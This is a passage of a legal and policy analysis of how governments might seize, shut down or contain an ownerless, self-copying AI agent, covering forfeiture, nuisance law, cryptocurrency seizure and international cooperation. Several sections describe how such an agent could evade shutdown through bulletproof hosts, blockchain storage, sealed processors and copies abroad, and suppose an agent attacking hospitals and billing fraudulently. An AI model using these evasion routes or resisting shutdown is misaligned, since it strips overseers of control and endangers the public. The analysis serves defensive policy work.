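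The US government uses a similar procedure for *civil forfeiture*, in which it takes property connected with a crime. The same federal rules cover both kinds of case (OpenJurist, *Supplemental Rules for Admiralty or Maritime Claims and Asset Forfeiture Actions*). The government files a sworn complaint that names the property as the defendant, as in *United States v. One 1962 Aero Twin Commander 500B*, in which the District Court of the Virgin Islands issued a decision in 2023. If officials don't already hold the property and no court has frozen it, a judge must find probable cause before ordering its arrest.

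The government must then notify anyone it knows might have a claim, and usually publish a notice too. Supplemental Rule G, which CustomsMobile reproduces, requires the notice to describe the property and give the deadline for claims. A newspaper notice normally appears once a week for three weeks. The government often uses its own forfeiture website instead and gives people 60 days to file a claim, according to *Responding to a Civil Complaint for Forfeiture In Rem*, a law firm's guide. If someone files a valid claim, the government must prove that it is more likely than not entitled to the property. If nobody does, the government can ask for a default judgment.

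The arrest matters more than the judgment for stopping an agent, because a court can order an arrest at the start of the case, whereas a default judgment would probably take at least two months. The court can also preserve arrested property that stays in someone else's possession and prevent its removal, according to a committee note in GovInfo (2009). A judge could arguably use this power to leave a server in a cloud company's building and order the company to keep it switched off.

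### Whether somebody must have committed a crime

The government can win a civil forfeiture case without convicting anyone or even identifying a suspect. A U.S. Congress report on a 1997 reform bill explains that the procedure depends on the legal fiction that an object can be guilty of wrongdoing, whether or not its owner is to blame.

But forfeiture still requires that somebody committed a crime. The Congressional Research Service's *Crime and Forfeiture* (2015) explains that modern forfeiture exists only where a statute allows it. The main federal statute, section 981 of title 18, covers property involved in money laundering and the proceeds of many crimes, including fraud and hacking. People commit those crimes knowingly or intentionally, so evidence that nobody runs the agent would undermine a forfeiture case, as it would the kind of order used against botnets.

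If an object caused a person's death, English law once let the Crown take the object or its value as a *deodand*, even if no one had committed a crime. Parliament abolished deodands in 1846, but Congress has since passed laws that also allow action against a thing regardless of anyone's intentions. Federal courts can condemn contaminated food without deciding whether anyone meant to contaminate it. The Consumer Product Safety Act lets a federal safety commission ask a court to seize a product that poses an imminent and unreasonable risk of death or severe injury.

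An agent that sells security reports to businesses probably isn't a consumer product, so the commission couldn't use this power against Pellwick's agent. But the Act is a good model for a law on ownerless agents. Congress could let a court order the seizure of software and the accounts it uses on proof that the software was causing serious harm. The government would no longer have to show that a person was behind it.

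### What legal scholars have proposed

Very little legal scholarship discusses suing an AI agent as a thing, and no court is known to have arrested one. The outcome of such a case can therefore only be inferred from cases about other property.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* makes the most direct proposal, which is modelled on legal actions against ships. A court could give judgment against an ownerless agent, seize its money and "arrest" its core software. The agent would have a limited form of legal personhood for this purpose.

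A court does not have to treat something as a legal person to seize it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) points out that English courts can treat a ship as the defendant without making it a legal person. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes modern in rem jurisdiction as simply a way to help a claimant whose opponent is unknown or out of reach. Since the law already treats an AI agent as property, a court could seize it as property. *Law at the Speed of AI* leaves open whether an agent that has lost its principal should ever become a legal person, and a government could use in rem proceedings without waiting for an answer.

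The comparison with ships has other problems. Arresting a ship often works because the owner wants it back and will pay to have it released, but nobody would pay to release an ownerless agent. A ship also can't copy itself. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* recognises that an agent might clone itself and get new credentials, much as a dishonest business avoids its debts by closing one company and opening another. It suggests that agents should need a registered title to do business and that a court could seize this title, but an agent that had never registered would have no title to seize.

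### What a court could seize

| Thing | Where it is | How officials would get control | Main legal difficulty | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Wherever the machine stands | Take it, or order the host to keep it off | It usually belongs to an innocent company | Stops the copy on that machine |
| Running process | In a machine's memory | Have the host suspend it | It probably isn't separate property | Stops it until someone or something restarts it |
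| Copy of the weights | On a storage device | Copy or delete the file | The developer may hold rights in the model | None on copies elsewhere |
| Domain name | Usually treated as being where the registry or registrar is | Have the registry or registrar transfer it | Needs a trademark claim or a crime | Cuts off a website, and perhaps updates |
| Cryptocurrency | Has no obvious location | Get the private key or a custodian's help | Must usually be linked to a crime | Leaves the agent unable to pay from that balance |

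A government most wants to stop the running process, but that is more an activity than an object. Similarly, a court can't arrest a ship's voyage, but it can end the voyage by arresting the ship. So it would make sense to name the server, or the customer's account on it, as the defendant.

The server's owner could object. Federal forfeiture law protects *innocent owners*, including those who did not know about the crime and those who learned of it and did everything that could reasonably be expected to stop it. This gives officials some leverage over a hosting company. Once they warn the company that an agent is using its machine for crime, it may have to suspend the account to keep this defence. But this leverage depends on the machine being subject to forfeiture, and Section 981 covers the proceeds of hacking much more clearly than the computers used for it.

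Seizing a copy of the weights would achieve little by itself. If the model's weights are freely available, the agent can download another copy. If they are proprietary, the developer may have a claim to them and would probably help delete the stolen copy anyway.

A court can treat something intangible as if it were in a particular place, as American courts do with domain names. Under section 1125(d)(2) of title 15, passed in 1999, a trademark owner can sue a domain name if the owner can't find the registrant or can't bring them before an American court. The owner sues where the registrar, the registry or another domain name authority is located. The registrar must give the court control of the name and may not transfer it during the case. The court can cancel the name or transfer it to the trademark owner, but can't award damages.

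In *Harrods Limited v. Sixty Internet Domain Names* (2002), the London department store used this law against names that an Argentine company had registered through a company in Virginia. The Argentine company objected that it had too little connection with Virginia. The Supreme Court had held in 1977 that in rem cases must meet the same standard of fairness as cases against people. *Realspace Sovereigns in Cyberspace* explains that the Supreme Court expected this to make little difference when the dispute was about the property itself. The appeals court reasoned similarly and allowed the Harrods case to proceed.

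A hospital could use the 1999 law if an agent sent false bills from a web address that imitated the hospital's trademarked name. The hospital would get the address without having to find anyone. The law wouldn't cover an attack that didn't involve such an address, and the agent would keep running after losing the address.

### Seizing cryptocurrency

Only someone who has a wallet's private key can transfer cryptocurrency out of it. A court can declare that the government owns the coins, but whoever has the key can still spend them.

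In October 2025 the US government filed a forfeiture case against about 127,271 bitcoin, then worth around $15 billion. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint In Rem* (2025) alleges that the coins came from investment frauds run from forced-labour compounds in Cambodia and directed by Chen Zhi, the chairman of a Cambodian business group. The government already had the coins, so the complaint doesn't ask the court for help in getting them.

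How the government got the coins is still disputed. Hackers emptied the wallets of Chen's bitcoin mining business in December 2020, according to VnExpress' *Bí ẩn 127.000 Bitcoin giữa ông trùm Chen Zhi và chính phủ*. His group later posted about 1,500 messages on blockchains asking for the coins back. The Department of Justice has not explained how or when it gained control of the coins. In March 2026, Chen's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case and make the government explain. Prosecutors replied that he had no standing to take part.

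Cambodia sent Chen to China in January 2026, but the case in New York has continued without him. *Byteing Back* (Cioffi, 2026) explains that this is because the government had sued the bitcoin and already held it. An ownerless agent's wallet would be no harder to sue, but officials would first have to get the key.

Authorities may not need the key to seize cryptocurrency if a company can control the currency. The issuers of some *stablecoins*, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value, can freeze them. Hackers stole more than $6 billion from the exchange Binance in late October 2026. Within a month the government had obtained a restraining order on about $1.1 billion of USDC, a stablecoin issued by Circle, and filed a forfeiture case against it. Texas Border Business' *U.S. Seeks to Recover Over $1B Stolen by North Korea*, which reprints the government's announcement, credits Circle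 with valuable assistance. By then the United States had helped to freeze, seize or return a total of $2.9 billion, a little under half of what the hackers took.

All three copies of Pellwick's agent pay from one wallet, and each has the key. If investigators found the key in the files from the US cloud account, they could get a seizure warrant and move the money before any copy could react. They should file the forfeiture case afterwards, because a published notice would give the agent time to move the money itself. Seizing the money would affect all three copies, including the one on the foreign server, and officials would not have to find the machines. But the copies would keep running until their prepaid rent ran out, and they could open a new wallet for future customers.

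The government would also need a legal claim to the money. Payments from people whom the agent billed for work they never ordered might be proceeds of fraud, if prosecutors could show that a person was behind it, but payments from willing customers might not be. If the agent kept its funds in a smart contract that nobody could alter, there might be no usable key or custodian, and *Van Loon* suggests that the contract itself might not be property.

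### Property that nobody owns

An agent without an operator can still have a legal owner. When a person dies, their property normally passes to their estate and then to heirs. When a British company dissolves, its remaining property passes automatically to the Crown as *bona vacantia*, or ownerless goods, under the *Companies Act 2006*.

If Pellwick had been an English company, the Crown would now own the copyright in its program and any surviving rights under its hosting contracts. The Government Legal Department's *Bona vacantia dissolved companies (BVC1)* confirms that copyrights and the benefit of agreements can pass to the Crown in this way. As Pellwick's successor, the Crown could therefore ask a British cloud company to close the account without using any emergency power. It could also claim that the agent was infringing its copyright by copying the program to other machines, which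 might persuade some hosts to remove the copies.

But the Crown wouldn't get the agent's passwords or keys, and it might not want the agent. The Government Legal Department does not manage these assets or take formal possession of them before selling them. It can *disclaim* an asset, which means the law treats the asset as never having passed to the Crown. It usually disclaims contaminated land and dangerous property, and would probably disclaim a harmful agent too. It also doesn't handle foreign assets. The Isle of Man Government's *Property of Dissolved Companies* says the Crown's claim to property abroad may depend on local law, so two countries might disagree about who owns a copy.

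The Crown would therefore be the agent's legal owner but not its operator, because it might not be able to stop the agent. Ownership would not make the Crown responsible for the company's debts, because those debts normally end when the company dissolves. Ministers could help by telling the department to refer any running software to a cybersecurity agency before disclaiming it.

Bringing the company back might be more useful. An English court can restore a dissolved company, usually within six years, and someone with a claim against it can apply. In Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, a court can appoint a receiver to take charge of a dissolved company's property if a creditor or anyone else with good cause asks. A receiver for Pellwick could act as the customer and tell the US cloud company to close the account. This wouldn't stop the other copies, but the government would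 again have someone to address. It may also be the simplest way to satisfy a cloud company that wants its customer's permission before acting.

Property can also become ownerless through abandonment, when an owner intentionally gives it up. Losing a password or forgetting about an agent would not normally be enough. Fagan proposes giving an untraceable agent to its first captor, following the law on wild animals. He makes an exception for an agent on a private server, where the server's owner would also own the agent and could cut the power or remove the drives. He would not treat a large cloud company as the owner unless it could easily isolate or delete the agent.

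Fagan argues against making the government the automatic owner, because the government would have no control until someone captured the agent and might act more slowly without competition. The first point is convincing, as the rules on dissolved companies show. The second applies better to useful agents than to dangerous ones, since officials have plenty of reason to hurry when an agent is attacking hospitals. His proposed race to capture agents would also require changes to the hacking laws, which forbid most people from breaking into computers to claim one.

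### Destroying a danger before a judgment

In the early 1880s New York declared illegal fishing nets a *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with rights that the public shares, and let anyone destroy them on sight. An official named Steele destroyed fifteen nets, and the owners sued him. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *Lawton v. Steele* (1894). Each net was worth about $15, and a court case over it would have cost far more. The Court compared the law to killing diseased cattle or pulling down houses in the path of a fire.

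The Court required that the public in general need such a measure, and that it be reasonably necessary and not unduly oppressive. It would not have let a customs officer destroy a smuggler's ship without a court hearing, because a ship was too valuable. It also noted that an owner could sue afterwards, and that the official would then have to prove the destruction was justified. Three justices dissented, according to animallaw.info's *Lawton v. Steele*.

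Later cases suggest that the urgency of the danger can matter as much as the value of the property. In 1908 the Court let Chicago seize and destroy rotten food without a prior hearing. In 1974 it allowed officials to seize a yacht without one, partly because a yacht can sail away. In 1993 it held that the government must normally hold a hearing before seizing land, which can't be moved. The case for acting before a hearing is stronger for an agent that can copy itself to another country in minutes than for a yacht.

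Officials can also stop an agent without destroying anything of value. They can save its files, suspend the process, and restart it if they turn out to be wrong. The server may be worth more than $100,000, but they can leave it intact. But a restart won't make up for every loss, because customers may have needed the agent while it was suspended.

New York's officials had a statute that identified the nuisance, but no American legislature is known to have passed one for AI agents. Without such a law, a state could sue under general nuisance law. California's definition of a public nuisance, for example, includes things that injure the health of a considerable number of people. An agent that keeps knocking hospital systems offline might qualify, and the state wouldn't have to prove that anyone committed a crime. But courts sometimes reject new uses of nuisance law. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest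 court refused to extend it to a company that marketed opioids.

A nuisance suit could also give a court someone to order to act. In 1940 the House of Lords held that a landowner could be liable for a nuisance created by a trespasser if the landowner knew about it and did nothing reasonable to end it. American law has a similar principle for land. If a cloud company ignored warnings about an ownerless agent on its servers, a court that extended this principle to servers could order the company to suspend the agent. This would help fill the gap in federal emergency powers over a domestic agent on an uncooperative company's machines. A nuisance suit is more promising than forfeiture because it doesn't depend on a hidden criminal, but no court is known to have applied nuisance law this way.

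Geography would still limit the order. In an 1862 Supreme Court case summarised by Chan Robles, an online law library, several people were responsible for a nuisance. The claimant could leave out those beyond the court's reach but had to sue in the district where the nuisance was. By analogy, a state might need a separate case for each place where a copy of the system runs.

The doctrine of *necessity* lets officials damage innocent people's property to prevent a greater disaster. At common law, the owner of a house destroyed to stop a fire usually got no compensation. In 1952 the US Supreme Court refused compensation to oil companies whose depots in Manila the US Army had destroyed to keep them from the Japanese. In 1964 Britain's House of Lords held that compensation was owed for similar destruction in Burma, but Parliament reversed the ruling the following year. American judges still disagree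 about whether compensation is owed when police wreck an innocent person's home while pursuing a suspect, and in 2024 the Supreme Court declined to settle the question.

If officials damaged a cloud company's equipment, the company could therefore end up paying to protect the public. Congress could avoid this by promising to compensate any host that wasn't at fault. Compensation would cost little compared with the damage from a dangerous agent, and companies would have less reason to hesitate before cooperating.

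### Objections to forfeiture

Critics of civil forfeiture say it gives owners too little protection. In 1996 the Supreme Court let Michigan take a car that a woman owned with her husband after he had used it for sex with a prostitute, although she knew nothing about it. Congress changed federal procedure in 2000 to make the government prove its case and to give innocent owners a general defence. The *DUE PROCESS Act of 2016* (U.S. Congress, 2016) proposed further changes to the same rules but did not become law. Owners still have to file a claim on time, and many must pay for their own lawyer.

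This objection is weaker if the target really has no owner. But officials may be wrong about that, and perhaps no one will come forward to correct them. Customers may also have money or data in the agent's accounts. The 127,271 bitcoin had dozens of claimants, and Cioffi reports that the court accepted claims even after the December 2025 deadline.

Many forfeitures never reach a judge because federal agencies can usually take personal property worth up to $500,000 if nobody files a claim. They must generally notify interested people within 60 days of the seizure, according to Justia's *General rules for civil forfeiture proceedings* (2022). An ownerless AI agent can't file a claim, so an agency could keep the agent's money without presenting evidence in court. The original Spore.fun agent's $114,000 would have been well under the limit. For forfeitures of agents' property, Congress should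 require a judge's approval and have the judge appoint a lawyer to test the government's evidence.

Critics also object that agencies profit from what they take. Federal law lets the government share forfeited property with the police forces that helped seize it, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §981*. Since March 2025, a presidential order has directed forfeited bitcoin into a national reserve. In the EIN Presswire release *Victim’s Attorney*, a law firm seeking clients among the victims complains that victims must go through a separate, discretionary process to get any of it. The firm has an interest in saying so, but the bitcoin's value had fallen by $6 billion while the victims waited.

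The profit motive remains even when there is no owner to oppose the government, and the money may look easier to take. That motive could also distract officials from stopping the agent, because its wallet may be worth a lot while the process doing the harm has no resale value. Fagan would use the profit motive deliberately, by offering a bounty to whoever first captures or eliminates a malicious agent. The government should pay the bounty only once the agent has stopped. A hunter who received a share of the wallet would gain by waiting while the agent earned more.

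## Hosting that no single company or state can switch off

A court can decide what happens to an agent's server without hearing from an owner, but somebody still has to turn the server off. *Censorship-resistant hosting* is designed so that no single company or state can remove what customers store or run on it. An agent could rent from a company that ignores complaints, keep its files on volunteers' computers, put programs on a public blockchain, or rent strangers' machines through a decentralised market. Governments and companies have usually slowed down, but not stopped, criminals who use some of these methods. A capable AI model should be harder to hide than the criminals' software because it needs far more hardware.

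### Hosts that ignore complaints

A *bulletproof host* is a company that knowingly rents servers to criminals and doesn't cooperate with court orders or complaints. One such host, Virtualine, boasted on a hacking forum about how much abuse it had ignored. In March 2026 it began selling extra protection to customers worried about the police, according to Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (2026). Virtualine promised that if the police made an official request, it would move the customer to an unconnected shell company and restart the server there, so an order to shut down the server would only have triggered the move.

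A bulletproof host still needs other companies to carry its traffic. Each large network has an identification number that other networks use to direct traffic to it, and carriers can refuse traffic for a particular number. But *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), by the US agency CISA and partners in five other countries, warns that a host can get a new number in two to five business days and move its old internet addresses to it. Hosts also spread their machines across several networks, so blocking a whole network may cut off innocent customers.

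Many of these hosts rent their machines from ordinary companies that don't know who the customer is. The Hacker News' *U.S. Sanctions First VPN Service and Malware Cryptor Seller Over Ransomware Support* (2026) reported that the administrator of First VPN Service, which the United States sanctioned in July 2026, had used false names to get servers from companies that might have refused him. If investigators can trace an agent to such a machine, they can bypass the host and go to the company that owns the machine.

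CISA suggests that carriers block a host's malicious addresses for a set period, such as 90 days, and then ask the host or its carrier to confirm that the abusive customers have gone. If nobody acts, the carriers would block the addresses again. They could also write these rules into their contracts with each other. But this is only advice, and a carrier that makes money from the host may not want to follow it.

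### What came back after sanctions and seizures

Stark Industries, a host that appeared two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, became a major source of cyberattacks on European targets. The European Union sanctioned its Moldovan owners on 20 May 2025, but the media had reported the plan twelve days earlier. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* found that Stark had begun moving its Russian infrastructure to another company by 10 April. After the sanctions, Stark rebranded as the.hosting under the Dutch company WorkTitans. Recorded Future concluded that the sanctions had caused no significant or lasting disruption.

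KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) reports that the sanctions also didn't cover MIRhosting, a Dutch provider that had supplied one of Stark's two main internet connections. WorkTitans got all of its connectivity from MIRhosting.

On 18 May 2026, Dutch investigators arrested the men who ran the two Dutch companies, on suspicion of making resources available to sanctioned businesses, and seized more than 800 servers. The investigators believe WorkTitans was a front, according to Help Net Security's *Authorities seize 800 servers used for cyberattacks and disinformation* (2026). Andrey Nesterenko, who runs MIRhosting, denied evading sanctions and told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that the hardware had changed hands before the sanctions took effect. Whatever a court decides, the case suggests that sanctions can be useful even when the host survives them,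 because they made it a crime for companies in the Netherlands to keep the host running, and Dutch police could act against those companies.

| Host | Action | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Aeza Group | US sanctions, July 2025 | Moved infrastructure to another network |
| Stark Industries | EU sanctions on its owners, May 2025 | Continued under a new name |
| Media Land | US, British and Australian sanctions, November 2025 | Still active two months later |
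| WorkTitans | Dutch arrests and seizure of over 800 servers, May 2026 | Customers lost data, but scanning from the network continued |
| Virtualine | Seizure of its main domain and dozens of servers, October 2026 | Hundreds of virtual servers went offline; a second website was in use within hours |

Most of the evidence about which networks came back is from companies that sell security services, which have an interest in showing that threats persist. Silent Push tracked Aeza's move, Team Cymru's *MediaLand Isn't Dormant* measured Media Land's traffic over one week in January 2026, and ELLIO's *Sanctioned, Seized, Still Scanning* covers the network after the Dutch raid. But their findings are consistent with one another, and anyone with similar equipment could check whether a network is still sending traffic.

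Seizing physical servers did more than imposing sanctions or seizing a domain name. A bulletproof host's website mainly attracts customers, so seizing it barely affects an agent that is already renting a machine. Computer Crime Research Center's *FBI Seizes Domain of Bulletproof Hosting Provider Virtualine* (2026) reports a warning from TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency, that customers might still have access to Virtualine's machines. The Dutch police, however, seized machines and obtained data on more than 3,000 customers, according to Cybernews' *Bulletproof hosting provider taken offline in crackdown*. Such records could help officials find an agent's other copies.

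Bulletproof hosting is also less stable than its name suggests. Silent Push counted 50 such hosts that lost their network numbers in the year before the Virtualine seizure. An agent with no operator that relied on these hosts would have to move often and manage each move itself.

### Files on volunteers' computers

Some file-sharing systems identify a file by a fingerprint calculated from its contents. Any computer with a matching copy can supply the file, so deleting one copy leaves the others available. In March 2023 somebody used such a system to share the weights of LLaMA, a model that Meta had released only to approved researchers. Meta asked websites to remove links and copies, but it couldn't get the weights back from everyone who had downloaded them.

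A government can order volunteers in its own country to delete a file, if it can identify them. It can also issue orders to companies that store files for a fee and to websites that help people find or download them. These orders make the file harder to get but probably won't remove every copy.

However, a stored file doesn't run by itself. If officials stop every running copy, a backup on volunteers' computers will stay inactive unless a person or an automatic service elsewhere restarts it. Officials should therefore look for whatever could restart it, which may be a small program on a cheap server, before trying to delete every copy.

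### Glupteba and the Bitcoin blockchain

A public blockchain is a shared record that thousands of computers keep. Nobody can normally delete an entry, because the other computers would reject the altered record. Google (2021) alleged in a lawsuit that the criminals behind the Glupteba botnet used this property to protect their control over more than a million infected devices.

In December 2021 Google worked with hosting companies and the network company Cloudflare to take down the command servers of the Glupteba malware. Over the previous year it had closed 1,183 Google accounts and 908 cloud projects and removed about 63 million documents spreading the malware. But Google's *Disrupting the Glupteba operation* warned that the criminals would probably try to regain control. When the usual servers didn't respond, infected computers searched the Bitcoin blockchain for a message giving the location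 of a replacement.

No court could have had that message deleted. Officials also couldn't post a stop command, like the one the FBI sent with Coreflood, because posting required the criminals' private key. But the blockchain gave the computers only the address of the replacement server, which was an ordinary machine that a host could switch off. Defenders could find it by reading the same public messages.

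The takedown had a real but temporary effect. SecurityWeek's *Glupteba Botnet Still Active Despite Google’s Disruption Efforts* reports that the security company Nozomi Networks found that a campaign begun in November 2021 ended after about two months and that the criminals needed six months to build another. The new campaign used more than a dozen Bitcoin addresses, up from one or two in the early campaigns, and relied more on servers hidden behind an anonymity network. Even so, Google's *A ruling in our legal case against the Glupteba botnet* reports 78% fewer infected machines a year after the takedown. By late 2023, Unit 42, a security research team at Palo Alto Networks, was tracking a widespread new campaign in countries from Greece to Brazil.

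Google won its lawsuit by default after the judge found that the defendants had tried to mislead the court. She ordered them and their American lawyer to pay Google's legal fees. The defendants were believed to be in Russia, so the court could easily enforce the order only against the lawyer.

The criminal group behind Glupteba took six months to rebuild it, buy new infrastructure and spread the malware again. An ownerless agent would have to do all this itself, so its recovery might be slower or might fail. But a capable agent could also recover faster than the group did.

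### Tornado Cash after the sanctions

Tornado Cash depended on its blockchain much more than Glupteba did, because the mixer's smart contracts ran there. After the Treasury sanctioned the mixer in August 2022, the code-sharing site GitHub suspended its developers' accounts, and Circle froze USDC held at the sanctioned addresses. The service became harder for ordinary people to use, but the contracts kept running.

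In *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024) found that the number of transactions and the diversity of users fell immediately after the sanctions and stayed lower. But net flows into most of the pools recovered to their earlier level or exceeded it. The sanctions seem to have driven away many cautious users without making the service unworkable for the rest.

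The government could also pressure *validators*, the people and companies who run the computers that add transactions to the blockchain. Some are large cryptocurrency exchanges with offices and bank accounts. Axios' *Sanctions have slowed Tornado Cash, but usage is rising* (2024) reported that a study had found validators increasingly unwilling to process Tornado Cash transactions. Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025) looks at the validators who propose each new block (a batch of transactions).

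Validators who refuse Tornado Cash transactions usually only delay them, because Ethereum, the blockchain that Tornado Cash uses, chooses a new validator to propose a block every 12 seconds. If 90% of proposers refuse a transaction, it takes an average of ten turns, or two minutes, to reach one who accepts it. If 99% refuse, the average wait is 20 minutes. Validators could exclude the transaction completely only if a majority also rejected any block that contained it, which would be a much more drastic step and need cooperation across many countries.

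The Treasury removed the sanctions in March 2025, after the *Van Loon* ruling that nobody could own the contracts. The New York Fed's measurements end before then, so they don't show whether lifting the sanctions brought users back. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted one of the developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but the contracts kept running.

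An agent could use similar contracts to hide its money, but it would still need someone to accept it. A host that takes cryptocurrency has to pay for electricity and equipment, so it will probably need an exchange to convert at least some of what it earns. Exchanges can refuse coins they trace to the agent, which makes those coins less useful to the host. Virtualine promised customers that nobody would flag their bitcoin payments as illicit, but Chainalysis, another company that traces cryptocurrency, linked Virtualine's payment addresses to ransomware groups.

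### Why a blockchain can't run the model

A smart contract can hold an agent's money, instructions and messages, but running a capable model in one would be extremely slow. Every validating computer repeats the same calculation, so Ethereum limits the work in each block, measured in units called *gas*. A multiplication uses 5 units and an addition uses 3. In late 2025 the limit was 60 million units per block.

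OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download, uses about 5.1 billion of its parameters (the learned numbers in the weights) to produce each *token*, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word. Assuming one multiplication and one addition per parameter, producing one token on Ethereum would use about 41 billion units of gas. That would fill 680 blocks and take more than two hours, even if nobody else used Ethereum and reading the weights used no gas. An agent advertised as living on a blockchain therefore almost certainly runs its model elsewhere, on machines that somebody can unplug.

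### Renting computers from strangers

Customers on a decentralised computing market pay in cryptocurrency, often without a central company approving the deal. If the market's software is open source, shutting down the group that wrote it may not stop other people from running it.

The software's maintainers could still release a version that rejects the agent's jobs. Machine owners would have to install the update, and many probably would if the agent were attacking hospitals. Whoever runs the market's main website could also remove the agent's listings. The agent could come back with a new wallet, so the maintainers would need to recognise the program as well as the account that paid for it.

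Sealed processors (trusted execution environments) make an AI agent harder to shut down because they hide it from the machine's owner, who may have to stop every customer's work to be sure of stopping the agent.

Manufacturers of these processors may be able to help keep an agent off a particular machine. A careful customer checks that a processor is genuine before sending it any secrets, and this check relies on certificates from companies such as Intel, AMD and Nvidia. A manufacturer could withdraw a machine's certificate, and an agent that made the check would then refuse to move its keys there. This wouldn't stop a copy that was already running, and it would also harm the machine's other customers.

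The same check can produce a fingerprint of the program a customer loads. A market could refuse any job whose fingerprint matched the agent's, although the agent could get a new fingerprint by changing a line of its code. Accepting only approved programs would be more effective, but it would make the market much less open, and the market's maintainers might refuse.

Sealed processors can also be breached. In October 2025, researchers including a team at Georgia Tech showed that someone with physical access to a machine and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD systems. Police laboratories might therefore be able to recover an agent's wallet key if the machine's owner cooperates. This would take skill and time, and later processors may block the attack, but the finding weakens the claim that nobody can ever see inside.

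### The hardware a capable agent needs

A strong AI model usually can't run on an ordinary home computer, as Glupteba could, because its weights have to fit in memory that a processor can read very quickly. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released with open weights in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, while an Nvidia H200 processor has 141 gigabytes of memory. Five H200s could just hold the weights, but the model also needs working memory, so a server with eight is more practical.

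Such a server can draw about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as eight average American homes. Renting one would cost $20 an hour at an illustrative price of $2.50 an hour for each processor. At that rate, the original Spore.fun agent's $114,000 would last less than eight months, compared with 13 years at a dollar an hour.

Splitting the model among ordinary computers is of limited help because the machines have to pass intermediate results to one another for every token, and home internet connections are far slower than the links inside a server. In 2022 a volunteer project called Petals ran a model with 176 billion parameters this way and produced about one token a second. Later versions were faster with smaller models. An agent that depended on dozens of strangers' computers would also have to cope whenever one disconnected.

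Some models can run on less hardware. All of gpt-oss-120b fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. In 2025 Apple sold a desktop computer for around $10,000 that could run a compressed version of DeepSeek-R1 at a usable speed on less than 200 watts, too little to stand out on an electricity bill. That machine could run one agent slowly, but not the hundreds that attacked Hugging Face together. Small models are also improving, so a given level of ability requires less hardware over time.

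It isn't clear how many suitable machines the decentralised markets have. Counts on their websites can be badly wrong. In April 2024, io.net discovered that people had registered huge numbers of nonexistent processors to collect rewards. Even an accurate count would overstate the capacity for large models, because eight processors in different cities can't replace eight in one server.

### Whether such an agent would be unstoppable

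Hu and Fangting's claim that nobody could stop an agent in sealed hardware is more plausible if the agent can keep finding new machines. The history of censorship-resistant hosting gives this claim some support. Virtualine had another website within hours, Glupteba recovered after six months, and Tornado Cash never stopped. An agent could combine these methods by keeping its weights with volunteers, its money on a blockchain and its running copies with strangers. If officials blocked one method, the agent would still have the others.

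But the programs that survived best were small, and most had people to repair them. A bulletproof host can keep a phishing website online with a cheap server from almost any supplier. A host for a large model has to buy or rent scarce processors, power them and replace them when police seize them. The agent must earn enough to pay for all this, and it may have few customers once its attacks become known.

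This second argument seems more convincing for an agent that needs a server like the one for DeepSeek-R1. A government would only have to shut down the hosts with hardware that can run the model, not every host on the internet. The agent would still need that hardware even if it relayed its traffic through hidden servers. If it used a commercial model instead, it wouldn't have to buy processors, but it would depend on a company that can refuse its requests.

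The argument is much weaker for an agent that can run on a single desktop. Millions of people could own a suitable machine within a few years, and no government has a list of them. Officials might only be able to limit what the agent could earn and attack, and hope its software eventually breaks down.

The size of the model behind Pellwick's agent determines which of these describes it. If each copy needs an eight-processor server, the foreign host must have at least one, and if it rents the server from a company in a more cooperative country, officials could go to that company. On the decentralised market, only a small share of owners would have a suitable server, and the software's maintainers could probably identify the listings even if they didn't know the owners' names. Contacting a few dozen owners is practical. If the model fits on a desktop, there might be tens of thousands of possible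 hosts, and the agent could move to another one before officials had contacted more than a small fraction of them.

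## Stopping a system that runs in several countries

An agent with copies in several countries can survive when one government shuts down every copy it can reach. That government will usually need others to act for it, because international law lets a state pass laws about conduct abroad but not enforce them there without permission. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated this rule in 1927, in a dispute between France and Turkey over a collision at sea. Unless a treaty or custom allows it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". American police therefore may not enter a data centre in Frankfurt and unplug a server without Germany's permission, and many governments believe the rule also bars them from switching it off remotely.

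The rule matters less when a company with an American office controls the foreign server. A US court can order the company to suspend the account, which its staff can do without leaving the United States. If the company objects that this would break German law, the court would have to weigh the two countries' interests. But a host with no staff, property or customers in the United States has little reason to obey an American judge.

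### Requests to another government

The traditional route is *mutual legal assistance*, in which one government formally asks another to use its own powers. A prosecutor sends a request to the justice ministry at home, which checks it and forwards it to its foreign counterpart. A prosecutor or judge in that country then orders the host to act, and the evidence comes back the same way. In 2013 a review group that President Barack Obama had appointed estimated that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests.

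The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty, speeds up the start of this process. The Cybercrime Convention Committee's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of 2 June 2026, but China and Russia are not among them. Each party must have a contact point that is available around the clock. Other parties can ask that contact point to have a customer's data preserved immediately, for at least 60 days, while prosecutors prepare the full request. Preservation only stops the host from losing or deleting the records, so the agent keeps running in the meantime.

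Governments could use other provisions of the convention to stop an agent. Parties must let their police remove data or make it inaccessible during a search, and one party can ask another to search and secure data on its behalf. Read together, these provisions might let the United States ask Germany to make the agent's files on a German server inaccessible. Police could also seize the server as evidence.

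Either request would have to concern a crime, and the convention's hacking offences require intent. As with American botnet warrants, a request would be harder to justify once investigators concluded that nobody controlled the agent.

The convention's Second Additional Protocol would let investigators ask a foreign provider directly for a customer's identity, and would create a faster procedure for cases where someone's life or safety is in imminent danger. It needs five parties to take effect. In June 2026 it had four (Costa Rica, Hungary, Japan and Serbia), and another 48 countries had signed but not ratified it.

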